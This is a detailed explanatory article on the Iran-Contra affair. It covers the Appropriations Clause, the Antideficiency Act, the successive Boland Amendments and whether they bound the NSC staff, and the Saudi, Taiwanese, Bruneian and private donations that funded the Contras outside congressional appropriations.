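# Iran-Contra and covert operations financed outside congressional appropriations

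## How Congress controls spending on covert operations

The Iran-Contra affair was a US political scandal over two secret operations that the Reagan White House ran between 1984 and 1986. In the first, staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on foreign and military policy, kept a Nicaraguan rebel army called the Contras supplied with weapons after Congress cut off its funding in October 1984. In the second, the same staff oversaw sales of American missiles to Iran, despite a US arms embargo, to win the release of American hostages in Lebanon. The two operations merged when the staff began spending profits from the Iranian sales on the Contras. The scandal became a constitutional dispute because Congress had tried to stop the Contra program by refusing to fund it, and the White House kept it going with money from foreign governments, private donors and the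 missile sales to Iran. The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987) called this an evasion of "the Constitution's most basic check on executive action" and counted $34 million from other countries alone. The Independent Counsel, Lawrence Walsh, whom a court panel appointed in December 1986 to investigate possible crimes, found that more than $47 million had passed through the accounts of the private network that carried out the operations.

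### The Appropriations Clause and the path of the money

The "power of the purse" is Congress's power to control government action by controlling government money. Its main legal basis is the Appropriations Clause, in Article I, section 9 of the Constitution, which lets money leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law." The rest of the sentence, quoted on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Power of the Purse* page, requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of what it receives and spends.

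European monarchs of the time often had income of their own. The Bourbon kings of France had permanent sources of revenue, so they could rule from 1614 to 1789 without calling the Estates General, the assembly whose consent they would otherwise have needed. English kings were more constrained, but Parliament often granted them revenue for life. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff, 2020) explains that in the American system, by contrast, Congress alone controls access to public money.

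Congress normally acts twice before the Army can buy trucks. An authorization act permits the program and often sets a ceiling on its funding, but it releases no money. A separate appropriation act then lets the Army draw a stated sum from the Treasury for the trucks. The Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, apportions that sum in writing, usually by quarter or by project, so that the Army does not run out before the year ends. When an Army official signs the contract with the manufacturer, the government incurs an obligation, a definite commitment that makes it legally liable to pay. The officials who certify the payment may have to repay the money themselves if the law did not allow it. Afterward, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, may investigate any receipt or use of public money.

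Congress often appropriates money for programs whose authorization has lapsed, including an estimated $332 billion in fiscal year 2020, and agencies may spend that money. They still need the appropriation, however. According to GAO's *The Legal Framework*, only Congress may give an agency the authority to commit federal money, including money the agency collects itself. GAO's legal opinions do not bind the executive branch or the courts.

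An appropriation need not be annual, however. The Supreme Court's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024) upheld a standing law that lets the bureau draw its budget from the Federal Reserve's earnings, up to a cap. The Court held that a law is an appropriation if it authorizes spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes. The First Congress had let the Customs Service and the Post Office fund themselves indefinitely from the revenue they collected. A federal agency can therefore lawfully fund itself from its own earnings if Congress has passed a law allowing it.

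### Why an agency cannot keep what it earns

The Appropriations Clause governs money in the Treasury, and the Supreme Court has held that it does not cover money the government holds elsewhere. In *United States v. Osborn* (1875), a federal court had confiscated a man's bonds and mortgages and collected about $20,000 on them. The president then pardoned him, and the Supreme Court let him recover the money without an act of Congress because none of it had reached the Treasury. Stiff adds that the Court seems never to have held that the Constitution itself requires an agency to deposit the money it receives in the Treasury. The legal scholar Kate Stith reads "Treasury" more broadly, as all funds belonging to the United States, wherever they are held. This disagreement bears on the later argument that a president may use money Congress never appropriated.

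Congress closed most of the gap by statute, though it took sixty years to do so. Until 1849 agencies commonly paid their expenses out of the money they collected. In 1845 customs agents turned over only 85 percent of the import duties they took in, and the part they kept came to more than a tenth of federal revenue in a typical year. In 1849 Congress passed the forerunner of today's Miscellaneous Receipts Act, which requires any official or agent who receives money for the government "from any source" to deposit it in the Treasury, without deductions and normally within three days. An official who fails to do so can be removed from office. Only Congress can make exceptions, and it has made many. The Justice Department, for example, can spend the proceeds of forfeitures on certain expenses.

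The Act also supports a broader ban on augmentation, which means adding outside money to an agency's appropriation without permission from Congress. In one small case, the Department of Energy owned clean uranium that it could sell and had decontamination costs to meet. If it had sold the uranium itself, it would have had to send the cash to the Treasury and pay for the decontamination out of appropriated funds, as the department admitted. Instead, under an agreement of December 2004, it transferred the uranium to a company, the United States Enrichment Corporation, which sold it and put the proceeds toward those costs. GAO concluded in 2006 that the department had circumvented the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, even though the company held the cash, because the company was acting as the department's sales agent and the department controlled what happened to the proceeds. In the Iranian missile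 sales of 1986, as the congressional committees described them, a private company similarly sold government property at a markup and an official directed where the surplus went.

If the department had signed a decontamination contract first, with no appropriation for the work, and counted on uranium sales to pay for it, the contract would have conflicted with the Antideficiency Act. The Act bars officials from spending or committing money before Congress appropriates it or beyond the amount appropriated. Congress passed it in 1870, frustrated that agencies would spend a year's money in a few months and leave it to choose between paying more and letting the work stop. The practice continued under the first version of the law. In fiscal year 1905 the Navy exhausted its appropriation in less than six months, partly because it had spent $500,000 on gun sights out of funds for the upkeep of ships.

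The Antideficiency Act also applies when an agency has enough money but breaks a condition on its use. If an appropriation act forbids spending on some purpose, no money in that appropriation is legally available for that purpose, and an official who spends it that way violates the Antideficiency Act. GAO and the Justice Department agree on this, but only GAO finds a violation when the condition is in some other law.

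A knowing and willful violation of the Act carries up to two years in prison and a $5,000 fine, but Stiff found no sign that the government had ever prosecuted anyone under it, and the usual sanction is a reprimand or less. An agency that breaks the rule must report itself to the president and Congress. Self-reporting works tolerably well for bookkeeping errors but is weak protection against officials who intend to keep Congress from finding out.

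### Paying for a covert action in the early 1980s

A covert action is a government operation abroad designed so that the government's role is not apparent or acknowledged. The need for secrecy complicates the ordinary budget process. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action*, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) often acted without congressional approval or notice until the mid-1970s. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 then required reports on CIA operations to as many as eight congressional committees.

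By the early 1980s, a lawful covert action began with a finding, the president's formal decision that the operation was necessary. An executive order required a written finding before any agency could proceed, and a personal determination by the president before any agency other than the CIA could carry out the operation. A finding did not then have to state who was paying. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* now requires a finding to specify whether any outside party will fund the operation, and bars it from authorizing a breach of any statute.

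The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1981* (1980) made the two congressional intelligence committees the recipients of reports on covert operations. The Director of Central Intelligence and the heads of all other agencies involved in intelligence had to keep the committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant operations that had not yet begun. The committees could not veto an operation. In extraordinary circumstances, the president could limit advance notice to the party leaders of both chambers and the senior members of the two committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* calls these eight members the "Gang of Eight". The Act also anticipated cases in which the president gave no advance notice. He then had to inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and give his reasons, but the Act set no deadline. Reagan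 had not reported the Iranian arms sales to the intelligence committees when the press revealed them, and the committees that investigated the affair recommended a limit of 48 hours.

Congress funded covert operations through ordinary appropriations whose amounts were secret. The main list in the 1980 act names ten agencies that may receive intelligence funds but gives no amounts. Those were in a classified Schedule of Authorizations, which went to the president and the appropriations committees. The Director of Central Intelligence or the Secretary of Defense had to notify the relevant committees at least fifteen days before exceeding a program's scheduled amount. The responsible members of Congress could see what an operation cost and cut its funding, although the cost was hidden from the public.

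The CIA had a Reserve for Contingencies, a fund that Congress appropriated in advance for needs not foreseen when the budget passed. A House Appropriations Committee team investigated the Reserve in 1976, and a later team examined it again. The CIA memo *HAC Surveys and Investigations (S&I) Staff Review of the Agency's CA Programs* lists among the later team's questions how far the agency was using the Reserve to supplement its regular budget lines. The Reserve and specific authorization by Congress both remain in current law, where the U.S. Code's *Funding of intelligence activities* section includes them among the few permitted ways to spend appropriated money on intelligence.

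The CIA could not legally use gifts in place of appropriations to fund its operations. The 1980 act let the agency's director accept gifts only for such things as artistic display and the welfare, education or recreation of employees, and "under no circumstances" for operational purposes.

### The people and the order of events

American support for the Contras began within this system. In 1979 the Sandinistas, a socialist movement, overthrew Nicaragua's American-backed dictator, Anastasio Somoza Debayle. The Contras were the armed groups that fought the new government, formed partly from the remnants of the old Nicaraguan military, according to the Levin Center's *The Iran-Contra Affair*. President Ronald Reagan feared Soviet influence in Central America and secretly authorized the CIA to help them, which it had begun to do by December 1981. Accounts differ on how much Congress knew at the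 start. The Levin Center writes that the administration bypassed Congress, but the congressional committees, which had the documents, describe a program based on presidential findings and appropriated funds, under which the CIA armed, clothed, fed and supervised the rebels.

Congress limited all aid to the Contras to $24 million for fiscal year 1984. In March and April 1984, it emerged that the CIA had helped mine Nicaragua's harbors without adequately notifying Congress, and support for the program collapsed. On October 12, 1984, Reagan signed a large spending bill containing Boland II, which barred agencies involved in intelligence from supporting the Contras' war.

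Reagan instructed Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser until December 1985, to keep the Contras together "body and soul." McFarlane headed the National Security Council staff, whose proper job was to coordinate policy among the departments, not to run operations. He gave the task to Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel on the staff, who came to manage both the Contra and Iran operations day to day. Vice Admiral John Poindexter, McFarlane's deputy and then his successor, approved North's conduct and testified that he had authorized the use of proceeds from the Iran operation for the Contras without telling Reagan. William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence, encouraged North. How much Casey knew is harder to establish because almost all the evidence comes from North, who had reasons to share the blame, and Casey died in May 1987 before the committees could question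 him.

At Casey's suggestion, North recruited Richard Secord, a retired Air Force major general, to handle the practical side. Secord and Albert Hakim, a businessman, built the network of companies, Swiss bank accounts, aircraft and a ship that they called the Enterprise. The operation skipped every step the law required. Reagan did not approve it in a written finding, nobody notified Congress, and nobody accounted to the government for the money.

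Foreign contributions started in June 1984, four months before Boland II, and at first went straight to accounts that the Contras controlled. North took charge of the funds in July 1985. Israel shipped the first American missiles to Iran in August and September 1985, with Reagan's approval. In November, part of another shipment was canceled, which left the Enterprise with more than $800,000 unspent, and North told it to spend the money on the Contras. The United States began selling arms directly to Iran in February 1986. On October 5, 1986, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of Secord's supply planes and captured an American crew member, Eugene Hasenfus. A Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales on November 3, and on November 25 Attorney General Edwin Meese announced that some of the Iranian money had gone to the Contras.

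## The Boland Amendments and whom they bound

Boland II was one of a series of laws in which Congress set a new rule on aid to the Contras for each fiscal year (October to September) from 1983 to 1987. The series was named after Edward Boland, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee. The House usually wanted to stop the aid and the Senate to continue it, so they bargained over the wording in each year's defense and intelligence bills. The congressional committees' report, *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), concedes that the resulting compromises lacked "the precision of a tax code."

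| Rule | In force | Agencies covered | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boland I | December 1982 to December 1983 | CIA and Defense Department | No spending for the purpose of overthrowing Nicaragua's government |
| Spending cap | Fiscal year 1984 | CIA, Defense Department and any other agency involved in intelligence | $24 million |
| Boland II | October 1984 to December 1985 | Same as the cap | No spending in support of the war |
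| Humanitarian aid | August 1985 to March 1986 | Any agency the president chose except the CIA and Defense Department | $27 million for food, clothing, medicine and similar aid |
| Fiscal 1986 rules | December 1985 to October 1986 | Same as the cap | Communications equipment and training, intelligence advice |
| Military aid | October 1986 to September 1987 | Whole government, under the State Department's supervision | $100 million, of which $30 million was humanitarian |

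### Boland I and the question of whose purpose counted

Congress had not voted any money specifically for the Contra program when it began. The CIA paid for it from the Reserve for Contingencies and told the two intelligence committees that the aim was to intercept arms going from Nicaragua to rebels in El Salvador. The committees first restricted the program in a secret annex to a law of September 1982. After newspapers began to report on a "secret war", the argument moved to the House floor.

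On December 8, 1982, Representative Tom Harkin proposed barring the CIA and the Defense Department from supporting any group's military activities in or against Nicaragua. Boland offered a milder substitute, which the administration accepted. It prohibited military support "for the purpose of overthrowing the government of Nicaragua" or of provoking a clash between Nicaragua and Honduras. Harkin then proposed cutting off any group that the agencies already knew was seeking to overthrow the government. The House rejected that version and adopted Boland's text by 411 to 0, and it became law on December 21.

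The Contras did want to overthrow the government, so the program's legality depended on whose purpose the law meant. Boland held that it meant the purpose of the aid's recipients, which would make the program illegal, while the administration held that it meant the purpose of the United States. In *Iran/Arms Transaction* (1987), Reagan's White House counsel, Arthur Culvahouse, records that Thomas Enders, a State Department official, told senators in April 1983 that the rebels sought to overthrow the Sandinistas but the United States did not.

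On this point the administration probably had the better legal argument. The sentence restricted how the CIA and the Defense Department could spend their money, so "purpose" most naturally meant the agencies' own purpose, and the House had just voted down a test based on what the rebels intended. Senator Christopher Dodd had warned when the law passed that it was "blue smoke and mirrors." It had other gaps, since it named only two agencies and covered only the money in that one appropriation act.

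### The $24 million cap and the mined harbors

Boland's next draft, introduced in April 1983, avoided the question of purpose. It would have barred spending that "would have the effect of supporting, directly or indirectly," military operations in Nicaragua by anyone. It also covered any agency "involved in intelligence activities." The House later voted 243 to 171 for an intelligence bill that included this ban. The Senate passed a version with no public restriction.

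Boland told the House that holding out would have failed. If the two chambers deadlocked, both the intelligence and the defense bills would die, and the CIA could keep paying for the war from stopgap funding and its contingency reserve. He expected those sources to provide much more than $24 million. The House negotiators therefore accepted a cap of $24 million from all sources for fiscal 1984. They chose the sum so that it would run out around June 1984, when the administration would have to ask for more or end the program. The cap appears in *Public Law 98-215* (1983) and, in matching words, in that year's defense appropriation.

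The cap was worded broadly to cover effects and indirect support, but how far it limited spending depended on how the CIA kept its books. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the CIA's part in the harbor mining on April 6, 1984, and the agency's role in attacks on oil facilities at the port of Corinto soon became public too. According to reports that the committees cite, the agency had charged the $1.2 million cost of a ship used in the mining to its general operating budget rather than to the Contra account.

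Barry Goldwater, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had defended the administration's reading of Boland I, but he now protested to Casey that his committee had not received proper notice of the mining. His Democratic vice-chairman, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, resigned in support of Goldwater and had to be persuaded to return. Both chambers voted to condemn the CIA's part in the mining. Nicaragua sued the United States in the International Court of Justice and won. The administration was asking Congress for another $21 million at the time, and House Speaker Thomas P. O'Neill pronounced the request "dead," according to the committees.

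### Boland II and the vote of April 1985

In August 1984 the House voted 294 to 118 for a complete cutoff of aid to the Contras. On October 3 the Senate rejected a similar ban by 57 to 42. House and Senate negotiators adopted the House's ban but added a way to lift it, to accommodate the Senate. A stopgap law put the ban into effect on October 3, and section 8066 of Public Law 98-473 replaced that law on October 12.

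Section 8066 applied to all of fiscal 1985 and covered "funds available to" the CIA, the Defense Department, or "any other agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities." None of those funds could be spent on anything that had the purpose or effect of supporting military or paramilitary operations in Nicaragua, directly or indirectly. After February 28, 1985, the ban could lapse and up to $14 million could become available if the president reported that Nicaragua was aiding rebels in neighboring countries and that military help for the Contras was necessary, and both chambers then passed a joint resolution.

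Members of the two chambers described this bargain differently. Boland told the House that the ban had no exceptions. He said it covered salaries and support costs, whatever an agency's accounting procedures, and even transfers of equipment that had cost nothing, which would have ruled out bookkeeping like that reported for the mining ship. In the Senate, Ted Stevens presented the law as a postponement. He said the Contras were already living on help from elsewhere in the world, and that the prospect of American money in the spring would encourage more of it. But he did not suggest that American officials could go on helping in secret.

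The CIA took the ban seriously at first. Headquarters ordered its field stations to "cease and desist" from anything that could count as direct or indirect support, and to meet the Contras only to collect intelligence.

Reagan sought aid for the Contras under the procedure the law provided, sending the required report in early April 1985. The Senate approved the aid on April 23 by 53 to 46, but the House defeated it by 180 to 248. The House vote makes it hard to argue that Congress had simply neglected the Contras or left its wishes unclear.

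### The partial return of aid in 1985 and 1986

Congress changed course that summer and passed a law providing $27 million in humanitarian assistance to the Contras, including food, clothing and medicine. The law excluded weapons, ammunition and anything else that could cause serious injury. Among its reasons, it cited an April trip to the Soviet Union by Daniel Ortega, Nicaragua's president. Boland II stayed in force, but Congress now stated that the government could exchange information with the Contras.

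Because money is interchangeable, private donors could spend everything they gave on arms if the Treasury bought the Contras' food. Boland called the idea "a fig leaf" for this reason, and pointed out that $27 million was a higher rate of spending than when the United States had supplied all the rebels' needs.

Congress also tried to stop the administration from getting other governments to aid the Contras in its place. The Pell Amendment, named after Senator Claiborne Pell, barred the United States from making foreign aid or arms sales conditional on the recipient's help for the Contras. The House and Senate members who settled the text could see that it was narrow. Representative Henry Hyde asked how an agreement differed from an understanding, and whether an official could still raise the subject in conversation. Jerry Christianson, a Senate staff director, answered that the amendment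 covered informal agreements but left other countries free to help on their own initiative. Dante Fascell, who chaired the meeting, doubted that it covered a telephone call that produced no understanding. An official could therefore ask for money as long as he offered nothing in return.

For fiscal 1986 Congress replaced the ban with a list of permitted spending. Intelligence agencies could assist the Contras' military operations "only as authorized" in a secret schedule. The schedule allowed communications equipment, training in its use, and intelligence advice, which eventually cost a total of $13 million. A permitted list is stricter in principle than a ban because it forbids whatever it omits, but the authorized items were vague, and the new law dropped the ban's phrase "directly or indirectly".

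Within a day of the law's enactment, the chairmen of the two intelligence committees disagreed about what it allowed. Lee Hamilton, who had succeeded Boland in the House, wrote that CIA officers could give no advice on the logistics that military operations depended on. David Durenberger, in the Senate, replied that general logistical advice was allowed. Culvahouse notes that on ten occasions between April and September 1986, the CIA passed information about supply drops to the private network that was flying in arms. The agency's general counsel relied on Durenberger's view to call this lawful, while its inspector general used Hamilton's to question it.

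On October 18, 1986, thirteen days after the loss of Hasenfus's plane, Congress authorized $100 million in aid to the rebels, including military aid. The money came in three installments, the last two of which depended on presidential reports. The law barred members of the armed forces and employees of any "department, agency, or other component" of the government from entering Nicaragua to give the rebels military advice, training or logistical support. It also barred American personnel from delivering the aid on Honduran or Costa Rican land within 20 miles of the Nicaraguan border.

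### Whether the ban covered the National Security Council staff

Section 8066 did not name the National Security Council. The ban applied to Oliver North and his colleagues as members of the council's staff only if that staff was an "agency or entity" involved in intelligence activities.

After the scandal broke, members of the administration argued that the Boland Amendments did not bind the National Security Council. The Council's job under its founding statute was to coordinate the work of other departments, and it did not traditionally conduct intelligence operations. They also contended that "agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities" was a term of art for the recognized intelligence agencies. A chart of the amendments among the White House papers in Joy Yanagida's *Boland Amendment* (1987) claims a "strong argument" for this reading, but talking points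 in Yanagida's *Boland Amendment Provisions* (1987) call the Council's status unclear and add, "The lawyers cannot agree."

Only one written opinion from the period supported the administration's position. Bretton Sciaroni wrote it in September 1985 as counsel to the President's Intelligence Oversight Board, a White House body that checked whether intelligence activities were legal. He admitted that the Council looked, on the face of the law, like a covered agency or entity, but concluded that the ban did not apply to it. He noted that Congress had not mentioned the Council, and he read the year's separate intelligence authorization act as evidence that Congress had not meant to include it. He also cited the Council's status as "a coordinating body with no operational role."

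That last premise was false, because North was by then running what he later called a "full-service covert operation." Sciaroni testified that nobody had told him about this and that he had based his conclusion partly on incorrect facts. The committees also questioned his credentials, since he had never practiced law before taking the job and this was his first opinion on a statute. The missing facts matter far more, because an experienced lawyer who believed that the staff only coordinated policy might well have reached the same conclusion.

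The opinion also warned that the ban could apply to North personally if the Defense Department, which section 8066 named, paid his salary. The department paid it throughout his time on the staff. Asked about this caveat, John Poindexter testified that "we were willing to take some risks" to keep the Contras alive. He said he had kept the opinion quiet because Congress would change the law if it learned that the staff thought itself exempt.

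Sciaroni (1990) later defended his work in *Boland in the Wind*, describing the amendments as compromises written in general and perhaps deliberately vague language. He objected to treating Boland's sweeping speeches as though Congress had enacted them. The objection has some legal weight. William Lytton, a White House lawyer, had found support for it in a 1984 appeals court opinion by Antonin Scalia, later a Supreme Court justice, who held that officials are bound by the text of an appropriation but not by Congress's expectations about their behavior.

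But the statute's text is the weakest part of the administration's case. Section 8066 named two agencies and then added any other agency involved in intelligence activities. The committees took that phrase to describe what an agency does. The ban would not have applied to the National Security Council staff if it had only coordinated policy, but once the staff took over a covert operation from the CIA, it was involved in intelligence. Under the opposite reading, the White House could have avoided the law by moving the same work to a different office. The absence of the Council's name proves little, because Congress added the general phrase so that it would not have to predict every office the president might use.

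The administration's lawyers disagreed about whether section 8066 covered the National Security Council staff. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that it did. According to Culvahouse's summary, the office reasoned that the section's plain language applied to the staff, and that Reagan's executive order on intelligence had made the Council the highest executive branch body on foreign intelligence matters.

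The conduct of the people involved also counts against the exemption. Robert McFarlane, who headed the staff when Boland II passed, testified that he had understood it to bar the staff from military support and from the CIA's former role. He asked why the administration would have worked so hard to repeal a law that did not cover it. McFarlane had no immunity from prosecution, so it would have helped him to say that the ban did not apply. However, his testimony about its reach also matched his 1985 letters assuring Congress that his staff was obeying the law.

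North and Poindexter told the committees that the National Security Council staff had discussed an exemption soon after the law passed. The committees found no document that mentioned one before August 1985, ten months into the ban. The staff had never asked the Justice Department, the White House counsel or the attorney general whether the law applied to them. North said that a law professor, John Norton Moore, had told him it did not, but Moore denied giving that opinion. The FBI found one legal analysis in North's files, a staff memorandum written for Representative Hyde, a supporter of the Contras, which concluded that the Council was clearly covered.

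North raised the exemption again when he faced criminal charges, but the judge ruled without deciding whether it applied. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (1988), Judge Gerhard Gesell acknowledged that the amendments were "not precise in some pertinent respects" and left open North's claim that Congress could not bind the president's foreign policy at all. Gesell reasoned that the president and his staff had been acting as if they were complying with the law, so North could not excuse deceiving Congress by arguing afterward that the law had never applied. Although the ruling left the question open, the wording of section 8066 and the behavior of the staff both support the committees' reading.

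### Why a ban on funds is weaker than a ban on conduct

Even if the staff was covered, section 8066 limited only spending. The chart in Yanagida's papers describes almost all of the laws as restrictions on "funds," "not on conduct." North relied on the same distinction. He testified that he had made every effort to avoid spending government money on the Contras, and he did not count his own salary.

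If a foreign king pays for rifles and a private company flies them to the rebels, no American agency signs a contract or draws Treasury money for the rifles, so a ban on agency funds does not cover the purchase. The agency spends money only on the official who arranges it, including his salary, office and telephone. Boland read the law as covering these costs. The committees believed that decisions by the head of GAO in other cases supported him, and the words "indirectly" and "effect" in the law also support his reading. On this reading, an official paid by a covered agency could not work on the operation at all.

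That reading makes the ban much stronger, but the violation would consist only of spending part of a Marine officer's pay. The law would not cover the millions of dollars he directed. A White House determined to continue could also give the work to someone paid by an agency the law did not cover, or to a private citizen. Because the ban expired with the funding it was attached to, Congress had to pass it again each year.

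In March 1985 Representative Mel Levine introduced a bill stronger than the Boland Amendments. It would have made it a crime for anyone in the United States, or any American abroad, to give the Contras money, goods or services, but it never reached the House floor. Yanagida's papers include press guidance that treats this as proof that Congress had left private and foreign support alone. That inference is reasonable for private donors acting on their own, but much weaker for government officials who directed the donors' money, since Levine's bill was not about what officials could do.

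*Public Law 99-569*, passed in October 1986, illustrates the alternative. It barred agencies involved in intelligence from "any form of cooperation, direct or indirect," with the government of South Africa, except for activities reasonably designed to help collect necessary intelligence. An officer who broke that rule could not defend himself by showing that someone else had paid. If section 8066 had barred covered agencies from assisting the Contras' war in any form, North's use of foreign and private funds would not have affected whether he violated it.

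A law that directly restricts what the president's staff may do abroad is easier to challenge legally than one that withholds money. Congress's control over appropriations is among its most secure powers, and even the administration's lawyers conceded that it could refuse money for the Contras. A direct restriction invites the objection that Congress is trying to conduct foreign policy itself. The White House was already making that objection to any reading of Boland II that would have limited Reagan's conversations with foreign leaders.

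## Money from foreign governments and private donors

On June 25, 1984, President Reagan met his senior advisers in the White House Situation Room to discuss Central America. The $24 million that Congress had allowed for the Contras that year had run out, and the administration did not have the votes in the House for more. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the ambassador to the United Nations, wanted a "maximum effort to find the money elsewhere." Secretary of State George Shultz also wanted money for the Contras, but he relayed a warning from James Baker, the White House chief of staff and a lawyer, that seeking it from other countries would be an "impeachable offense." Shultz said Baker had argued that the government may raise and spend money only through an appropriation by Congress.

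William Casey and Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, answered him, according to the minutes in the National Security Council's *National Security Planning Group Meeting*. Casey said that Baker had worried only about approaching other countries without telling the intelligence committees, and that he had dropped the objection on learning that the president's finding already provided for other countries to take part. Weinberger argued that the United States would merely be helping the Contras get money from others, not spending any itself.

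*Reagan Administration Officials Debate How to Support the Contras*, an abridged transcript from Social History for Every Classroom, shows that Vice President George Bush saw a problem with seeking outside money for the Contras only if the United States promised the donors something in return. Edwin Meese, then a presidential adviser, wanted to tell the Justice Department to find a legal basis for the plan. Robert McFarlane proposed that nobody approach a foreign government until the lawyers had answered. Reagan said that if the story got out, "we'll all be hanging by our thumbs in front of the White House."

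McFarlane later testified at Oliver North's trial that the consensus had been against Baker's view, according to the Los Angeles Times' *McFarlane Recalls Debate on Legality of Contra Plan*. His account overstates the agreement, since Shultz was still asking for the attorney general's opinion after Casey and Weinberger had spoken. McFarlane also did not tell the others at the meeting that Saudi Arabia had already promised him money for the Contras. On the day of the meeting, North told Adolfo Calero, who led the main Contra army, to expect the money within 24 hours.

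Casey saw Attorney General William French Smith the next day. According to a CIA lawyer's memorandum cited in *Iran-Contra Affair*, Smith had no legal concern about discussing the matter with other governments if they used their own money and did not expect the United States to repay them. Casey said he would tell the intelligence committees if the administration might use this option, but they did not learn of the Saudi money until 1987. Smith gave his advice more than three months before Boland II, so it could not settle what officials were allowed to do once the ban was in force.

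### The foreign contributions

| Donor | Amount | Date | Who asked | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | $8 million, at $1 million a month | From mid-1984 | McFarlane | Calero's accounts |
| Saudi Arabia | $24 million | Pledged in February 1985 | McFarlane, then Richard Secord | Calero's accounts |
| Taiwan | About $2 million | From late 1985 | John Singlaub, then an NSC official | The Enterprise's Swiss accounts |
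| Brunei | $10 million | Summer 1986 | Elliott Abrams | A stranger's Swiss account, by mistake |

The administration considered other countries before Saudi Arabia. Early in 1984 McFarlane asked an Israeli official whether Israel would train the Contras, with the idea that Israel would take over the whole program, and Israel declined. In April he sent an aide to ask only for money, and Israel declined again. Shultz, who thought the approach was a mistake, testified that McFarlane told him the aide had acted on his own. South Africa had offered help, but the CIA delayed accepting it because of the uproar over the mining of Nicaragua's harbors.

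In 1983 and again in 1984, Israel gave the Defense Department weapons that Israeli forces had captured from the Palestine Liberation Organization. The department passed them to the CIA, which gave many of them to the Contras as the appropriated money ran out. The US government admitted this for the purposes of North's trial in 1989. Because the weapons went through the CIA, they in effect added to its budget in kind.

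Probably in May 1984, McFarlane told the Saudi ambassador, Prince Bandar bin Sultan, that Congress would almost certainly refuse the Contras more money. Bandar offered $1 million a month until the end of the year. McFarlane insisted that this was a gift he had not solicited, but the Office of Independent Counsel's *Iran/contra* states that he convinced the Saudis to pay. He gave Bandar an index card with the number of a Contra bank account. He informed Reagan by putting a note in the president's morning briefing book, where others at the briefing were less likely to learn of the contribution. The note came back with word that Reagan was pleased.

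By early 1985 the first pledge had ended and Boland II was law. McFarlane testified that, because the ban prohibited soliciting, he had only described the Contras' plight to Bandar and hoped for a contribution. Secord then raised the subject at North's request, and *Iran-Contra Affair* records that Bandar replied, "You can stop twisting my arm." Bandar was almost certainly responding to a solicitation. The Saudi head of state agreed to another $24 million and personally told Reagan.

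Both investigations put the Saudi total at $32 million, but they differ on how quickly the money arrived. According to *The Enterprise and Its Finances*, a chapter of the Independent Counsel's report, the Saudis doubled their monthly payment in 1985, which would have spread the second gift over a year. The congressional committees concluded that all $32 million had arrived by March 1985. North reported in April 1985 that Calero had received $24.5 million since American funding ended, so some of the money probably came later than the committees thought.

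The Saudi money was large enough to reduce the effect of a refusal by Congress. When the House voted down a request for $14 million in aid in April 1985, the Saudis had already pledged $24 million. North believed foreign money would sustain small-scale operations for another six to eight months but could not win the war, and he wanted Congress to pay for something bigger. So he had reason to hide how well supplied the Contras were. "The Congress must believe that there continues to be an urgent need for funding," he wrote to Calero, in a message that *Iran-Contra Affair* reproduces. Members therefore voted without knowing what effect their refusal would have. Even the CIA's analysts were surprised that the Contras had grown, and could say only that the money seemed to come from private groups and perhaps some companies.

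In November 1984 John Singlaub, a retired Army major general, asked officials of Taiwan and South Korea in Washington for help with bullets, guns and antiaircraft missiles. The officials worried about openly defying Congress. Singlaub traveled to both countries in January with Calero's account number on an index card, and afterward told North that Taiwan wanted a signal that the administration would be pleased if it contributed. Neither country paid as a result of his efforts. Taiwan contributed only in late 1985, after an NSC official had given the signal. The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair counted $34 million from foreign governments before 1986. Subtracting the Saudi money leaves about $2 million from Taiwan. North had also hoped that China would donate antiaircraft missiles, but it agreed only to sell them.

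The last foreign gift, $10 million from the Sultan of Brunei, never reached the Contras. Elliott Abrams, the assistant secretary of state for Latin America, met a representative of the Sultan in London in the summer of 1986, after Congress had allowed the State Department to seek humanitarian aid for the Contras abroad. He used the alias "Mr. Kenilworth" and made his request in Hyde Park, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Abrams Details His Hard Sell to Brunei*. The money went to a Swiss businessman with no connection to the affair because the card North had supplied gave the account number's prefix as 368 instead of 386, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Swiss Man Got, Invested Sultan's Lost $10 Million*.

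Even with the correct account number, the transfer would have been a problem, because the intended account was used to buy weapons. In Brown University's transcript of the hearing, John Nields, the House committee's chief counsel, pressed Abrams on why he had never asked the Contras whether their $10 million had arrived. Abrams answered that he had repeatedly asked North, whom he "trusted implicitly," and denied knowing that the account was North's.

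### Channell, Miller and the White House briefings

Private Americans gave far less than Saudi Arabia did, and most of their money came through two men. Carl "Spitz" Channell, a fundraiser for conservative causes, ran a tax-exempt foundation called the National Endowment for the Preservation of Liberty. Richard Miller, who had worked on Reagan's 1980 campaign, ran a public relations firm, International Business Communications. The firm also held State Department contracts that paid it and Miller's partner, Francis Gomez, $441,084 over two and a half years.

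The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1988) describe how Channell and North raised money from private donors. Channell invited wealthy conservatives to Washington and put them up at the Hay-Adams Hotel at the foundation's expense. The guests went to a government building next to the White House, where North showed them slides about Soviet arms in Nicaragua and the Contras' needs. He often told them that as a federal employee he could not ask for money. The guests then crossed Pennsylvania Avenue to dinner at the hotel, where Channell and his staff looked for those most likely to give and asked them for donations.

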